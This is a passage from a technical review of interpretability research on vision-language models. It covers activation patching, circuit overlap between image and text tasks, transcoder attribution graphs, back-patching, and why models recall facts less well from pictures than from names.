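The method guarantees that the last token's score reaches 1 at the end, so the layer where the score begins to rise is more informative. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) reports this layer for models that judge whether an input is safe. When researchers changed part of an image, patching that region had a substantial effect in the early layers, but the effect then faded almost to nothing. Patching the last token became effective after that, at around layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, or 54% to 69% of the way through the models. Changing the text instead of the image shifted these layers by at most one.

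A claim should also hold at other token positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched activations between a picture of a blue banana and one of a yellow banana to see whether models would switch their answer. Patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, and patching only the text tokens changed at most 2%. In three larger models, patching only the image tokens had the same effect as patching the whole sequence. The last token must determine the answer by the final layer, so patching it probably had little effect because the patches came before the answer information had reached it.

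The result should hold under a different corruption, preferably one that uses a valid image, and researchers should patch in both directions. Noise is still common. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adds it to all the visual tokens in four model families. One of the models, Llama-3.2-Vision, uses cross-attention as BLIP does, so a restored vector could become corrupted again. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids this by using the same image in both runs. It changes only whether the prompt calls for what the image shows or for the model's prior knowledge, then patches the last token in each direction. This is a cleaner test of whether late layers override earlier ones, because neither run uses a corrupted image.

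Researchers should restore the outputs of attention and MLPs separately, as well as whole vectors. They should also vary the form of answer the model has to give. If a late effect appears when the answer is "yes" but disappears when the model has to write "1" instead, it probably concerns the wording of the answer.

Finally, the claim should correctly predict what the model can do without. Because the model can use fallback routes, a large drop in performance is better evidence than an unchanged answer. For BLIP, the obvious test is to block the question encoder's access to the image in layers 0 to 10 and leave it open in layer 11. If the image matters only at the end, BLIP should still answer that the cow is brown.

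## Whether image tasks and text tasks use the same circuits

When asked how many cows there are, a VLM should answer "three" both for a photograph of three cows and for the words "cow cow cow". Palacios and colleagues found that the last token's vectors for the image and text versions of a question become similar in the middle layers, but different heads and neurons could produce them. Researchers test this by identifying the components that each version of a task depends on and comparing the two sets.

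### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small set of components that is enough for most of a model's performance on a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each component in these circuits is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular token position, so the same neuron counts as one component at the word "many" and another at the last token.

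To test a circuit, they ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced the output of every component outside the circuit. The replacements came from a counterfactual prompt with a different answer. They then measured the logit difference (LD) between the right answer and the counterfactual answer:

faithfulness = (LD with only the circuit intact − LD with nothing intact) / (LD of the full model − LD with nothing intact)

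In an example with invented numbers, the right answer is "three" and the counterfactual answer is "five". The full model has a logit difference of 6. With every component replaced, the model computes the counterfactual answer and the difference is −4. If the difference is 4 when only the circuit is kept intact, the faithfulness is (4 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.8. For each task, Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness above 80%.

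### Five tasks in two forms

They wrote five tasks that a model can do from either an image or a text.

| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as "56 + 14" | The same kind of calculation printed on a white background |
| Colour order | A sentence giving the colours of four objects in a row | A 3D-rendered scene with four objects |
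| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph of the person or landmark |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture generated from such a description |

They divided each prompt into three parts: the data positions, which hold the image or the text that replaces it; the query positions, which hold a question that is almost the same in both versions; and the last token. Their wider aim was to explain why these models usually do better on the text version.

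### Estimating the importance of each component

Patching every component separately would take far too long. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in text models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and a circuit tied to positions multiplies this by the number of tokens. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the patches together:

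importance = | (activation in the counterfactual run − activation in the original run) × average gradient |

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the component's activation. Multiplying it by the difference in that activation between the two runs gives a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of patching. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component.

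A straight line is a poor estimate when the true response is curved. The integrated-gradients version takes the average of gradients at several inputs between the counterfactual and the original, here five:

input at step i = counterfactual input + (i / 5) × (original input − counterfactual input), for i = 1 to 5

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 in the original run and 5 in the counterfactual run, and the gradients at the five steps are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0. The last gradient is for the original input, so an estimate using only that input would be 3 × 0 = 0, and the neuron would seem irrelevant. The average gradient is −0.4, which gives an importance of |3 × −0.4| = 1.2. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that averaging the gradients produced more faithful circuits than using only the gradient at the original input.

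The intermediate inputs are blends that no real image or sentence would produce, so some components may be ranked wrongly. These errors cannot make an unfaithful circuit appear faithful, because the faithfulness test actually replaces the activations. But they can make a circuit larger than necessary, and they could make two circuits look more different than they are. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a component that works against the right answer can also rank as high as one that supports it.

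### How large the circuits are

Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuits contain an average of 7% of the components for text tasks and 15% for image tasks, but the individual sizes they list average about 5% and 13%. By either count, the image circuits are more than twice as large as the text circuits, a difference the researchers attribute to the greater number of image tokens.

Eight of the 30 circuits contain exactly 20% of the components, and none contains between 10% and 20%. Three of those eight have faithfulness above 92%, well over the threshold. The search seems to have moved straight from 10% to 20%, so some circuits probably include many components that are unnecessary for the task.

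Some of the circuits also come from tasks the model does poorly. Pixtral answered only about a quarter of the arithmetic questions correctly, whether they were presented as images or as text, so its arithmetic circuits mostly describe a computation that fails.

### Structural overlap

To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Large circuits share some components by chance, so they also measured the IoU of two random sets of the same sizes:

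normalised IoU = (IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible components. The text circuit contains 100 of them, the image circuit contains 200, and the two share 40. Together they contain 260 different components, so the IoU is 40 / 260 = 0.154. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 20 components, for an IoU of 20 / 280 = 0.071. The normalised IoU is then (0.154 − 0.071) / (1 − 0.071) = 0.09.

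Neurons greatly outnumber heads, so the researchers calculated the overlap score separately for each and averaged the two. They ignored exact position when comparing components at the data positions, because no image patch corresponds to a particular word in a list. The normalised overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% on average at the query positions and 38% at the last token. They reported that 18% of components were shared across the circuits as a whole.

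The low overlap at the data positions is unsurprising, since image tokens and word tokens are very different inputs. The 12% overlap at the query positions is more surprising, because the words there are nearly identical in both versions.

The maximum for these percentages is below 100%, because the normalisation corrects for chance but not for unequal sizes. In the example above, the text circuit could lie entirely inside the image circuit and still score only 46%. Much of the size difference between the real circuits may be at the data positions, so the maximum at the query positions is unclear. But 12% would be low even if the maximum were 46%.

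### Swapping parts between the circuits

Two different sets of components may still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by exchanging one part of the circuit at a time. To test the query part, they ran the text task with the image circuit's query part and the text circuit's data and last-token parts. They then did the reverse for the image task and averaged the two faithfulness scores. They scaled the average so that 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuits and 0 is the faithfulness when the same number of random components replace the exchanged part.

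Swapping the query part or the last-token part had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data part lowered it to the level of random components in all five tasks. The researchers conclude that the models handle images and text differently at the data positions, then process the question and produce the answer in functionally equivalent ways, despite using mostly different components.

The swap changes only which components keep their normal outputs, and doesn't move any vectors from an image run to a text run. A successful swap at the query positions therefore shows that the components important for images are also enough when the model works from text. It doesn't show that they compute the same thing in both cases, or that their outputs would be interchangeable.

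Patching activations between the image and text versions of a task would come closer to testing whether they use the same circuits. If the last token's vector from a text about three cows made the model answer "three" when patched into its run on a photograph of five cows, the two versions would have to represent the number in a compatible form at that layer.

Random components are also an easy baseline to beat, because most components in a large network contribute little to any particular answer. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks are hardly specific to their task. Disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under a method similar to Nikankin and colleagues'. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

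Nikankin and colleagues' circuits combine whole heads with single neurons, so it is unclear which result applies to them. If the query part from an unrelated task, such as factual recall, also kept the counting circuit faithful, the swap would show only that some components are generally useful.

The query swap also tests different things in different tasks. In sentiment and factual recall, the original and counterfactual prompts ask the same question, so replacing outputs at the query positions removes only what those tokens have taken from the image or text. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B names objects with almost no influence from the query tokens. If the models here handle sentiment and factual recall the same way, swapping the query part would do little harm regardless of what replaced it. In counting, the counterfactual can ask about a different object, so the query part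 also carries the question. A successful swap in counting may partly reflect that the model processes the same question the same way with an image as with text.

Nikankin and colleagues swapped only one part at a time, so it is also unclear whether the query and last-token parts would still work if both came from the other circuit.

### The failed data swap

Nikankin and colleagues had to discard the position of each component when they exchanged the data parts. A neuron that mattered only at the second digit of a written number became active at every image token. This probably did not cause the failure, since it leaves more of the model intact, which should normally help. But the test cannot show whether a neuron that matters at the word "tree" does a similar job at the patches showing a tree. One could measure the effect of discarding positions on performance by discarding them in a circuit's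 own data part, without any exchange between image and text.

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with speech in place of images and got the same result from the swaps. They gave short spoken or written statements to two models that accept both speech and text, Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox. Swapping the query or last-token parts preserved performance, while swapping the data parts reduced it to nearly the random level.

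The overlap at the query positions, however, was between 0.54 and 0.68, several times the average for images. At the data positions it was about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio but above 0.40 in Ultravox, even though the data swap still failed. Substantial overlap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for components to be interchangeable. Speech may be an easier case than images because a recording contains the same words in the same order as its transcript.

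### Whether low overlap means separate mechanisms

A model with two copies of the same mechanism can have two circuits that share no components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, an OR gate with two components, A and B. Either one alone is a perfectly faithful circuit with nothing unnecessary in it. A search that happened to pick A for text and B for images would suggest that the two tasks use different mechanisms, even though both components do the same thing in both tasks.

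Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found something similar in real models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They extracted 75 circuits from five text models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were, and the circuits differed in structure. But the connections found for common tokens also worked for rare ones and vice versa, and in four of the five models a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Circuits also differed when they repeated the search with equally common tokens. The method did detect a real difference in small networks they had trained to follow two separate rules.

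Their circuits did not distinguish token positions, so the result does not apply directly to Nikankin and colleagues' query positions. It also may not hold in every case, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different reasonable analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable.

Nikankin and colleagues do not report how much two circuits overlap when both are found for the same task in the same form. They could have measured this by dividing the text prompts for the counting task in half and finding a circuit from each half. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a closely related method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample from the same distribution of prompts. Results from other models give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect.

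| Comparison | Source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same task as image and text, query positions | Nikankin and colleagues | 12% |
| Same task as image and text, last token | Nikankin and colleagues | 38% |
| Same task as speech and text, query positions | Cho and colleagues | 54–68% |
| Same text task, circuits from two attribution methods | Li and Subramani | 23% (heads and MLP blocks), 16% (neurons) |
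| Different text tasks, circuits from one method | Li and Subramani | 56% (heads and MLP blocks), almost zero for most pairs (neurons) |

Changing only the attribution method can therefore reduce overlap almost to the level that Nikankin and colleagues found between image and text. Neurons are especially unstable across examples. In Li and Subramani's experiment, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Neurons account for half of Nikankin and colleagues' overlap score, so this instability may explain some of the low overlap.

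But a task can change form and still use many of the same heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared text tasks given to the model as instructions or as examples. On average, the two prompting styles shared 73% of the heads that represent the task. This figure is not directly comparable with 12%, because the paper defines these heads more narrowly than "important for the answer". But it suggests that the difference between image and text goes beyond the form of the prompt.

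The threshold adds another uncertainty. A circuit with 80% faithfulness may omit components that contribute to the remaining 20%, or backup components that matter only when others fail. Hanna and colleagues point out that many different circuits can reach a given faithfulness, and that a faithful circuit need not be complete. If some components just made the cutoff for the text circuit and just missed it for the image circuit, the score would count them as differences. Repeating the comparison at several circuit sizes would show how much the cutoff affects the score.

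There is good evidence that images and text are processed differently at the data positions, because the overlap is very low and the swap fails. At the query positions, the low overlap could reflect separate mechanisms, redundant copies of one mechanism, or an unstable search. The successful swap there favours the last two explanations but does not distinguish between them.

### Short answers and unfamiliar numbers

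Nikankin and colleagues used only questions with one-word answers and prompts in which each position always holds the same type of token. The models split numbers into digits, so for arithmetic the researchers measured patching's effect on the first digit of the result alone. Any part of the circuit that image and text tasks share at the last token might therefore do little more than turn a finished result into its first digit or word. In longer answers the model may need to use the image again, as Osaka and colleagues found for step-by-step counting. The components for handling images would then matter after the first word too.

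Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that models count images and text in the same way. They trained a small VLM, with a two-layer language model, to count black stones in pictures of Go boards and characters in a text. The training examples had up to 99 characters but at most 49 stones. The model then counted characters perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on pictures fell to zero at 50 stones. If it had connected pictures to its text-counting mechanism, it should have counted at least some of the larger groups of stones correctly.

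They also removed attention heads one after another to find a minimal set for each task, and in 73.58% of cases the sets for pictures and text did not overlap. They conclude that the model has two separate representations of number. However, this search has the same problem with redundant components as other circuit searches. The model could also tell whether the number of stones in a picture equaled the number of characters in a text, with an accuracy above 70% for much of the range above 49 stones, which would be hard if the two representations had nothing in common.

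Qwen3-VL-32B also counted much better in text than in pictures, but Pang and colleagues did not compare its heads, so the evidence for separate components comes only from the small model.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are awkward units because each can take part in many unrelated computations. Two studies from 2026 therefore traced circuits through features in Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers. They obtained these features with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. But instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, a transcoder takes in an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

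features = the k largest entries of ReLU(encoder matrix × MLP input + bias)

predicted output = decoder matrix × features + bias

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every layer on a mixture of text and images. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, at most 48 of which are active at any position. Because every feature has a fixed input pattern and a fixed output pattern, the researchers can calculate how one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

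An attribution graph records these contributions for a single prompt. Yang and colleagues run the prompt once, then fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had. Between features, the network is now linear, so the contributions simply add up:

contribution of feature A to feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

input to feature B = sum of all contributions to B

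For example, suppose a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "Mars" feature with a weight of 0.5, and a "reddish surface" feature has an activation of 3 and connects to it with a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3 to the "Mars" feature, for a total of 5. The graph also has nodes for the image and word tokens, the possible answers, and the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not predict. Yang and colleagues remove weak nodes and connections, and human experts then group features with similar meanings to produce a readable circuit.

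Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that information from a patch reached the word "planet", but not why the model attended to that patch. Selecting which patches to attend to is a large part of how a VLM uses an image.

### Where visual and semantic features merge

Yang and colleagues report that features responding to both a concept's appearance and its meaning emerge only from around layer 20, a relative depth of 0.59. In their circuit for a photograph of Mars, general visual features such as "planet" lead to more specific ones, and then to a joint feature for the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". This joint feature contributes most to the answer. They say that earlier layers mostly keep image and text features separate, but their other observations suggest different depths.

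| Observation | Layers |
|---|---|
| Features represent both appearance and meaning | From about 20 |
| Including images in training improves the transcoder's fit the most | Middle layers, such as 15 |
| Separate visual and semantic pathways join | Final layers |
| Parts of a pictured calculation activate features for numerals | Lower layers |

These observations may be compatible if simple concepts such as digits merge earlier than complex ones. The second observation is weak evidence about merging, though, because the researchers tested each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the better fit may partly reflect the difference between the two datasets.

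The layer 20 figure depends on human labels for features in a small number of circuits, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many joint features each layer has. The distinction between "visual" and "semantic" is also hard to apply. When Gemma answers "5" for an image of a hand with six fingers, Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the general meaning "hand" in their main discussion, but say in their detailed analysis that a visual feature for hands drives the circuit.

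Wybitul and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma 3. Text and image vectors matched in the early layers, but the match nearly vanished in the middle layers and partly returned later. The late return fits Yang and colleagues' joint features fairly well. The early match does not fit a gradual merger, but it depends on subtracting baselines, so an image and a word could match this way without activating the same feature.

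To test their Mars circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and activated features from the circuit for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the visual features affect the answer, at least in this example. But it is uncertain how often such a circuit would predict the original model's behaviour, because they ran the interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results by inspection.

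They also did not trace the same task in text or count the features the two versions share. For an image of a sum such as 1 + 2, they found visual features for the result, "3", and suggest that the model partly calculates in visual terms. They admit that it is hard to tell a feature that helps with a calculation from one that represents its result.

### Testing the traced pathways

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B and compared them with sparse autoencoders. They used each method to find the ten image patches most important to a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In the individual examples they show, the patches chosen with transcoders matched the described object better, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. They give no averages.

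As a control, they paired photographs with questions that need no image, such as "What is the capital of France?" Removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect on the answer, but this mainly confirms that the model doesn't need the photograph, since removing any other patches should have just as little effect. The graphs also showed few connections from the image to the answer, which is better evidence that the tracing method doesn't show visual pathways that don't exist.

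Damianos and colleagues do not name a layer where image and text merge. The paths in their graphs span about 32 layers on average but contain only about three nodes, so they don't narrow down where the merging happens by much.

They also tested whether the shape of a graph reveals hallucination. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions about images, 100 of which GPT-5 had labeled as hallucinated, and used five properties of each answer's graph as inputs to a logistic regression. These included the distance between connected tokens and how evenly activation is spread over the features. The AUC was 0.68, meaning that, given one hallucinated and one correct answer, the classifier would rate the hallucinated one as more likely to be hallucinated 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is weak, and it may partly reflect question type or text length, either of which could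 change the distance between tokens.

Features are also less specific than their labels suggest. In 10,000 captioned photographs, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active for a single kind of word token. Just over half were active for between 21 and 100 kinds, and 45 were active for all 2,413. A feature with a single meaning can still respond to many words, as a feature for animals should respond to "cow", "dog" and "horse". But a feature that is active for every word probably doesn't represent one concept. Yang and colleagues' transcoders have four times as many features per layer and may separate concepts better, though the researchers also often found several near-duplicate visual features active together.

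## What late alignment of image tokens costs

VLMs usually do a task better with text than with images. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counts correctly in 89% of Nikankin and colleagues' written lists but only 73% of their pictures. Through swapping experiments, they traced the difference to the data positions. They suspect it arises partly because image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the query tokens have already received information from them.

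They measured how closely image tokens resemble text tokens by running the image and text versions of a prompt and comparing vectors at the same layer. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity with any token of the matching text, then averaged over the image. Similarity rose with depth in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, although in Gemma it was high through most of the network. They report no comparison with mismatched prompts, so some of the rise may come from vectors in later layers becoming more alike whatever their content. Changes in the text vectors could also contribute, since Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens resemble text vectors from middle layers from the start of the network.

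There is better evidence that the model makes little use of image tokens in its late layers. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced part of the computation on image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models. Accuracy fell little when the replacement covered only the first or last few layers, but much more when it extended to the middle layers.

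Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, gave seven models blurred, noisy or dark photographs and, at different layers, replaced the image tokens' vectors with those from the clean versions. Beyond a certain depth, which varied by model, this no longer corrected most of the wrong answers. In the five models where they also tried a linear probe and the logit lens, they could still extract information from the image tokens beyond that depth with either method.

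In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar result differently. They replaced the image tokens' vectors in the last three layers of the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B with vectors from layers 2 to 4. The output hardly changed, and they conclude that image tokens change little. But the output would also stay the same if the tokens had changed a great deal and the model no longer used them in those last layers.

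### Moving late vectors into earlier layers

If the improved vectors arrive too late, supplying them earlier should help. Back-patching, a technique from research on text models, does this by feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) applied it to two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" The lower layers identify the inventor, so only the upper layers are left to find the mother, and they may lack the necessary knowledge. Back-patching often produced the right answer.

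Nikankin and colleagues did the same with image tokens. They ran the model on a picture and saved the vectors of all image tokens at one, three or five neighbouring layers. They then ran it again and inserted the saved vectors at the same number of earlier layers. For counting in Gemma, this worked best when they took vectors from three layers centred on layer 36 and inserted them around layer 5. From those earlier layers on, the query tokens could attend to image tokens that had already been through most of the network.

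Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The table gives the original gap (text accuracy minus image accuracy) and the gain, both in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B: gap | Gain | Pixtral-12B: gap | Gain | Gemma-3-12B: gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | 4.2 | −16.8 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
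| Colour order | 12.6 | 0.6 | −3.2 | 4.0 | 30.1 | 1.5 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 0.3 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 2.1 | 28.6 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The overall average implies a gain of about eight points in arithmetic, the fifth task. Individual gains vary widely, and without Pixtral's result on sentiment, the mean gain would be about 3.7 points. Pixtral had no gap to close in counting and colour order, where it was already better with pictures than with text.

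Back-patching improved factual recall the least, by 1.5 points on average. It also closed only about 5% of the gap in colour order for Qwen and Gemma, so it can also do little for tasks that don't involve recalling facts about pictured people or landmarks.

### How much of the gain comes from the search or from extra computation

Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best. They describe a search over source layers in the second half of the network and destination layers in the first half. For Qwen, which has 28 layers, that allows 195 pairs, or up to 585 settings with the three window sizes. They do not describe testing the best setting on questions left out of the search.

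The best of several hundred settings will usually show some improvement by chance, even if back-patching does nothing on average. Qwen's gain in factual recall amounts to about four of 1,265 questions, which is far too few to be evidence of an effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard benchmark, although those gains also come from a search for the best layers.

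Some of the best settings also don't fit the account that vectors move from late layers to early ones. Four of Qwen's five best settings fall outside the stated search range. For arithmetic, the best source was layer 11, well before the middle of the network, and for colour order the vectors moved only from layer 18 to layer 15.

Back-patching also gives the image tokens more computation. A vector moved from layer 36 to layer 5 goes through about 30 layers a second time. To test whether the extra computation explains the gain, Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to the text prompts, whose tokens need no alignment with text. The text prompts gained less than the image prompts in roughly 79% of cases.

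That control is weaker than it looks because text accuracy often had little room to rise. Qwen and Gemma already answered 99% of the written arithmetic questions correctly, and all three models scored above 97% on written sentiment. And in factual recall, text prompts gained more than image prompts for over half the layer pairs in Qwen and Gemma.

Repeating the back-patching up to ten times lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. This is some evidence that extra computation alone does not improve accuracy, but Nikankin and colleagues suggest that repeated patching pushes the vectors further from anything the model processed in training, which could hide a benefit.

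A more direct control is possible in Gemma, where image tokens resemble text through most of the network. Moving vectors between two layers with similar alignment would add computation but little alignment. If accuracy rose as much as with the best settings, late alignment would not be the main reason for the gain.

### Facts about pictured people and places

To say which country a pictured glacier is in, a model has to identify the glacier and then recall where it is. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) separated these two steps in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, each with a picture and at least two factual questions. For each model, they kept only the entities it could name from the picture, then compared its answers when shown the picture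 with its answers when given the name.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when given the name but only 27.6% when given the picture. For Qwen2-VL the difference was much smaller, 47.6% against 43.3%. When asked to name a pictured person's spouse or parent, the LLaVA models often named the pictured person instead, so they had evidently identified the person but not recalled the relative.

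Cohen and colleagues then asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify an entity and replaced all its image tokens with those from a picture of another entity. When they did this at any layer up to 14 of 32, the model always named the inserted entity. Its answer switched back to the original entity when they replaced the tokens at around layer 20. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B, a later adapter model, the switch came at layers 17 and 24. The researchers suggest that identification uses so many layers that too few remain for recalling the fact.

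This experiment shows when the answer stops depending on the image tokens, but the tokens may contain the identity much earlier. Cohen and colleagues tested this by holding the image tokens' vectors fixed from an early layer up to layer 20. When they fixed the vectors from layer 0, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the entities with one image encoder and over 30% with the other.

If late identification were the only cause of the performance gap between pictures and names, the gap should be smaller for entities that the model can identify in earlier layers. The table compares these entities with those that needed more layers.

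| LLaVA-MORE with | Identified | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy with name | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | Early | 26.0% | 44.2% | 18.2 |
| CLIP encoder | Late | 19.2% | 34.7% | 15.4 |
| SigLIP encoder | Early | 23.4% | 41.7% | 18.3 |
| SigLIP encoder | Late | 16.8% | 33.8% | 17.0 |

The gap is slightly larger for the entities identified early, but the loss as a share of the accuracy with the name is slightly smaller for them (41% against 45% with CLIP, and 44% against 50% with SigLIP). By either measure, early identification makes little difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early but reaches the query tokens too late to help. Salazar and colleagues' patching results may be related, since the models they tested named objects without passing the identity through the words of the question.

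### Where factual recall normally happens

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) compares this process with how text models recall facts. When a text model processes "Perito Moreno Glacier", MLPs in the early layers add facts about the glacier to the vectors at its name. Later, attention heads at the last token extract the fact needed for the answer, here "Argentina". If a VLM identifies a pictured glacier only in the middle layers, the image's vectors have already passed the early MLPs that would have added these facts.

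They tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each, again keeping only entities the model could name. Eleven did worse with pictures than with text. The largest relative loss was 43.9%, a fall of 18 points from 41% to 23%. In the LLaVA models they examined, they used gradient-based estimates and found important components only at the last token, in the middle to late layers. The text models inside them also relied on early layers at the entity's name. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing with pictures, used both locations for both kinds of input.

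Venhoff and colleagues got a matching result with probes, which they trained to recognise 50 kinds of object from the average vector of the question tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high throughout. These probes show at which layer an object's identity reaches the question tokens, but it may appear in the image tokens earlier. They also don't show that the model uses it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found that the middle layers of three VLMs encoded answers the models did not give, and standard patching showed no causal effect for those encodings.

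Venhoff and colleagues' patching experiment is more informative. For each of three LLaVA models, they took 100 questions that the model answered wrongly and its text counterpart answered correctly. They saved the text model's MLP outputs at the entity's name and inserted them into the VLM's early layers. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% with random token positions and 13% with back-patching.

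The experiment shows that LLaVA's later layers can use facts supplied early, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues chose the position for each question by estimating where the patch would most favour the text model's answer, which was always correct. They also reported the best of several layer ranges. The random positions were chosen without such an estimate, so selection may account for part of the difference between 35% and 16%.

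The low score for back-patching is not strong evidence against it either, because each model was tested with one fixed setting. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the vectors were inserted at layers 13 to 23, probably too late to reach the early MLPs.

Having the model write out the entity's name should also help, because it can then process the name as text from layer 1. Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to describe the image, identify the entity and recall background knowledge before answering. In the text version, the models only had to recall background knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent.

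| Model | Name, direct answer | Picture, direct answer | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral fit the timing explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits it less well, because reasoning raised its score with pictures by 15 points even though probes had found the entity early. Reasoning must also help it in some other way.

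Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) argue in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that identification is slow even in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the models a false statement about an entity, followed by its name or picture and a question. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma used its own knowledge instead of the false statement in 2% of cases when given the building's name and 83% when given its picture.

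Blocking attention from the name to the false statement made the models favour their own knowledge much more, mostly through the MLPs. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the statement had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that a name activates a conflict with the statement early enough to suppress recall, but a picture activates it too late. However, disabling the early MLPs at the image tokens weakened the stored answer most in these two models, so the models do seem to recall facts there, as Venhoff and colleagues found. The image tokens may instead fail to match a building with its written name at any layer.

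### Timing or weak recognition

Some of the gap in factual recall comes from the model failing to recognise the entity, not from late alignment. Nikankin and colleagues, who describe no step for removing unrecognised people and landmarks, found gaps of 38 points for Pixtral-12B and 14 for Gemma-3-12B. Venhoff and colleagues removed unrecognised entities and found gaps of 5 and 0 points for the same models. The two studies asked different questions, but recognition probably accounts for much of the difference between their results. Failed recognition would also explain why back-patching helps so little, since moving a vector to an earlier layer cannot add an identity that the vector doesn't encode.

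In newer models that reason before answering, recognition seems to be the main problem. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on questions about pictured entities. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the entity for another, and 84.9% of those disappeared when the question named the entity. These models can write down the name before they recall the fact, so late identification should affect them less.

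A model may also fail because it doesn't know the fact. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 6% and 11% of the questions in two datasets from the photograph, and naming the entity raised this only to 8% and 14%.

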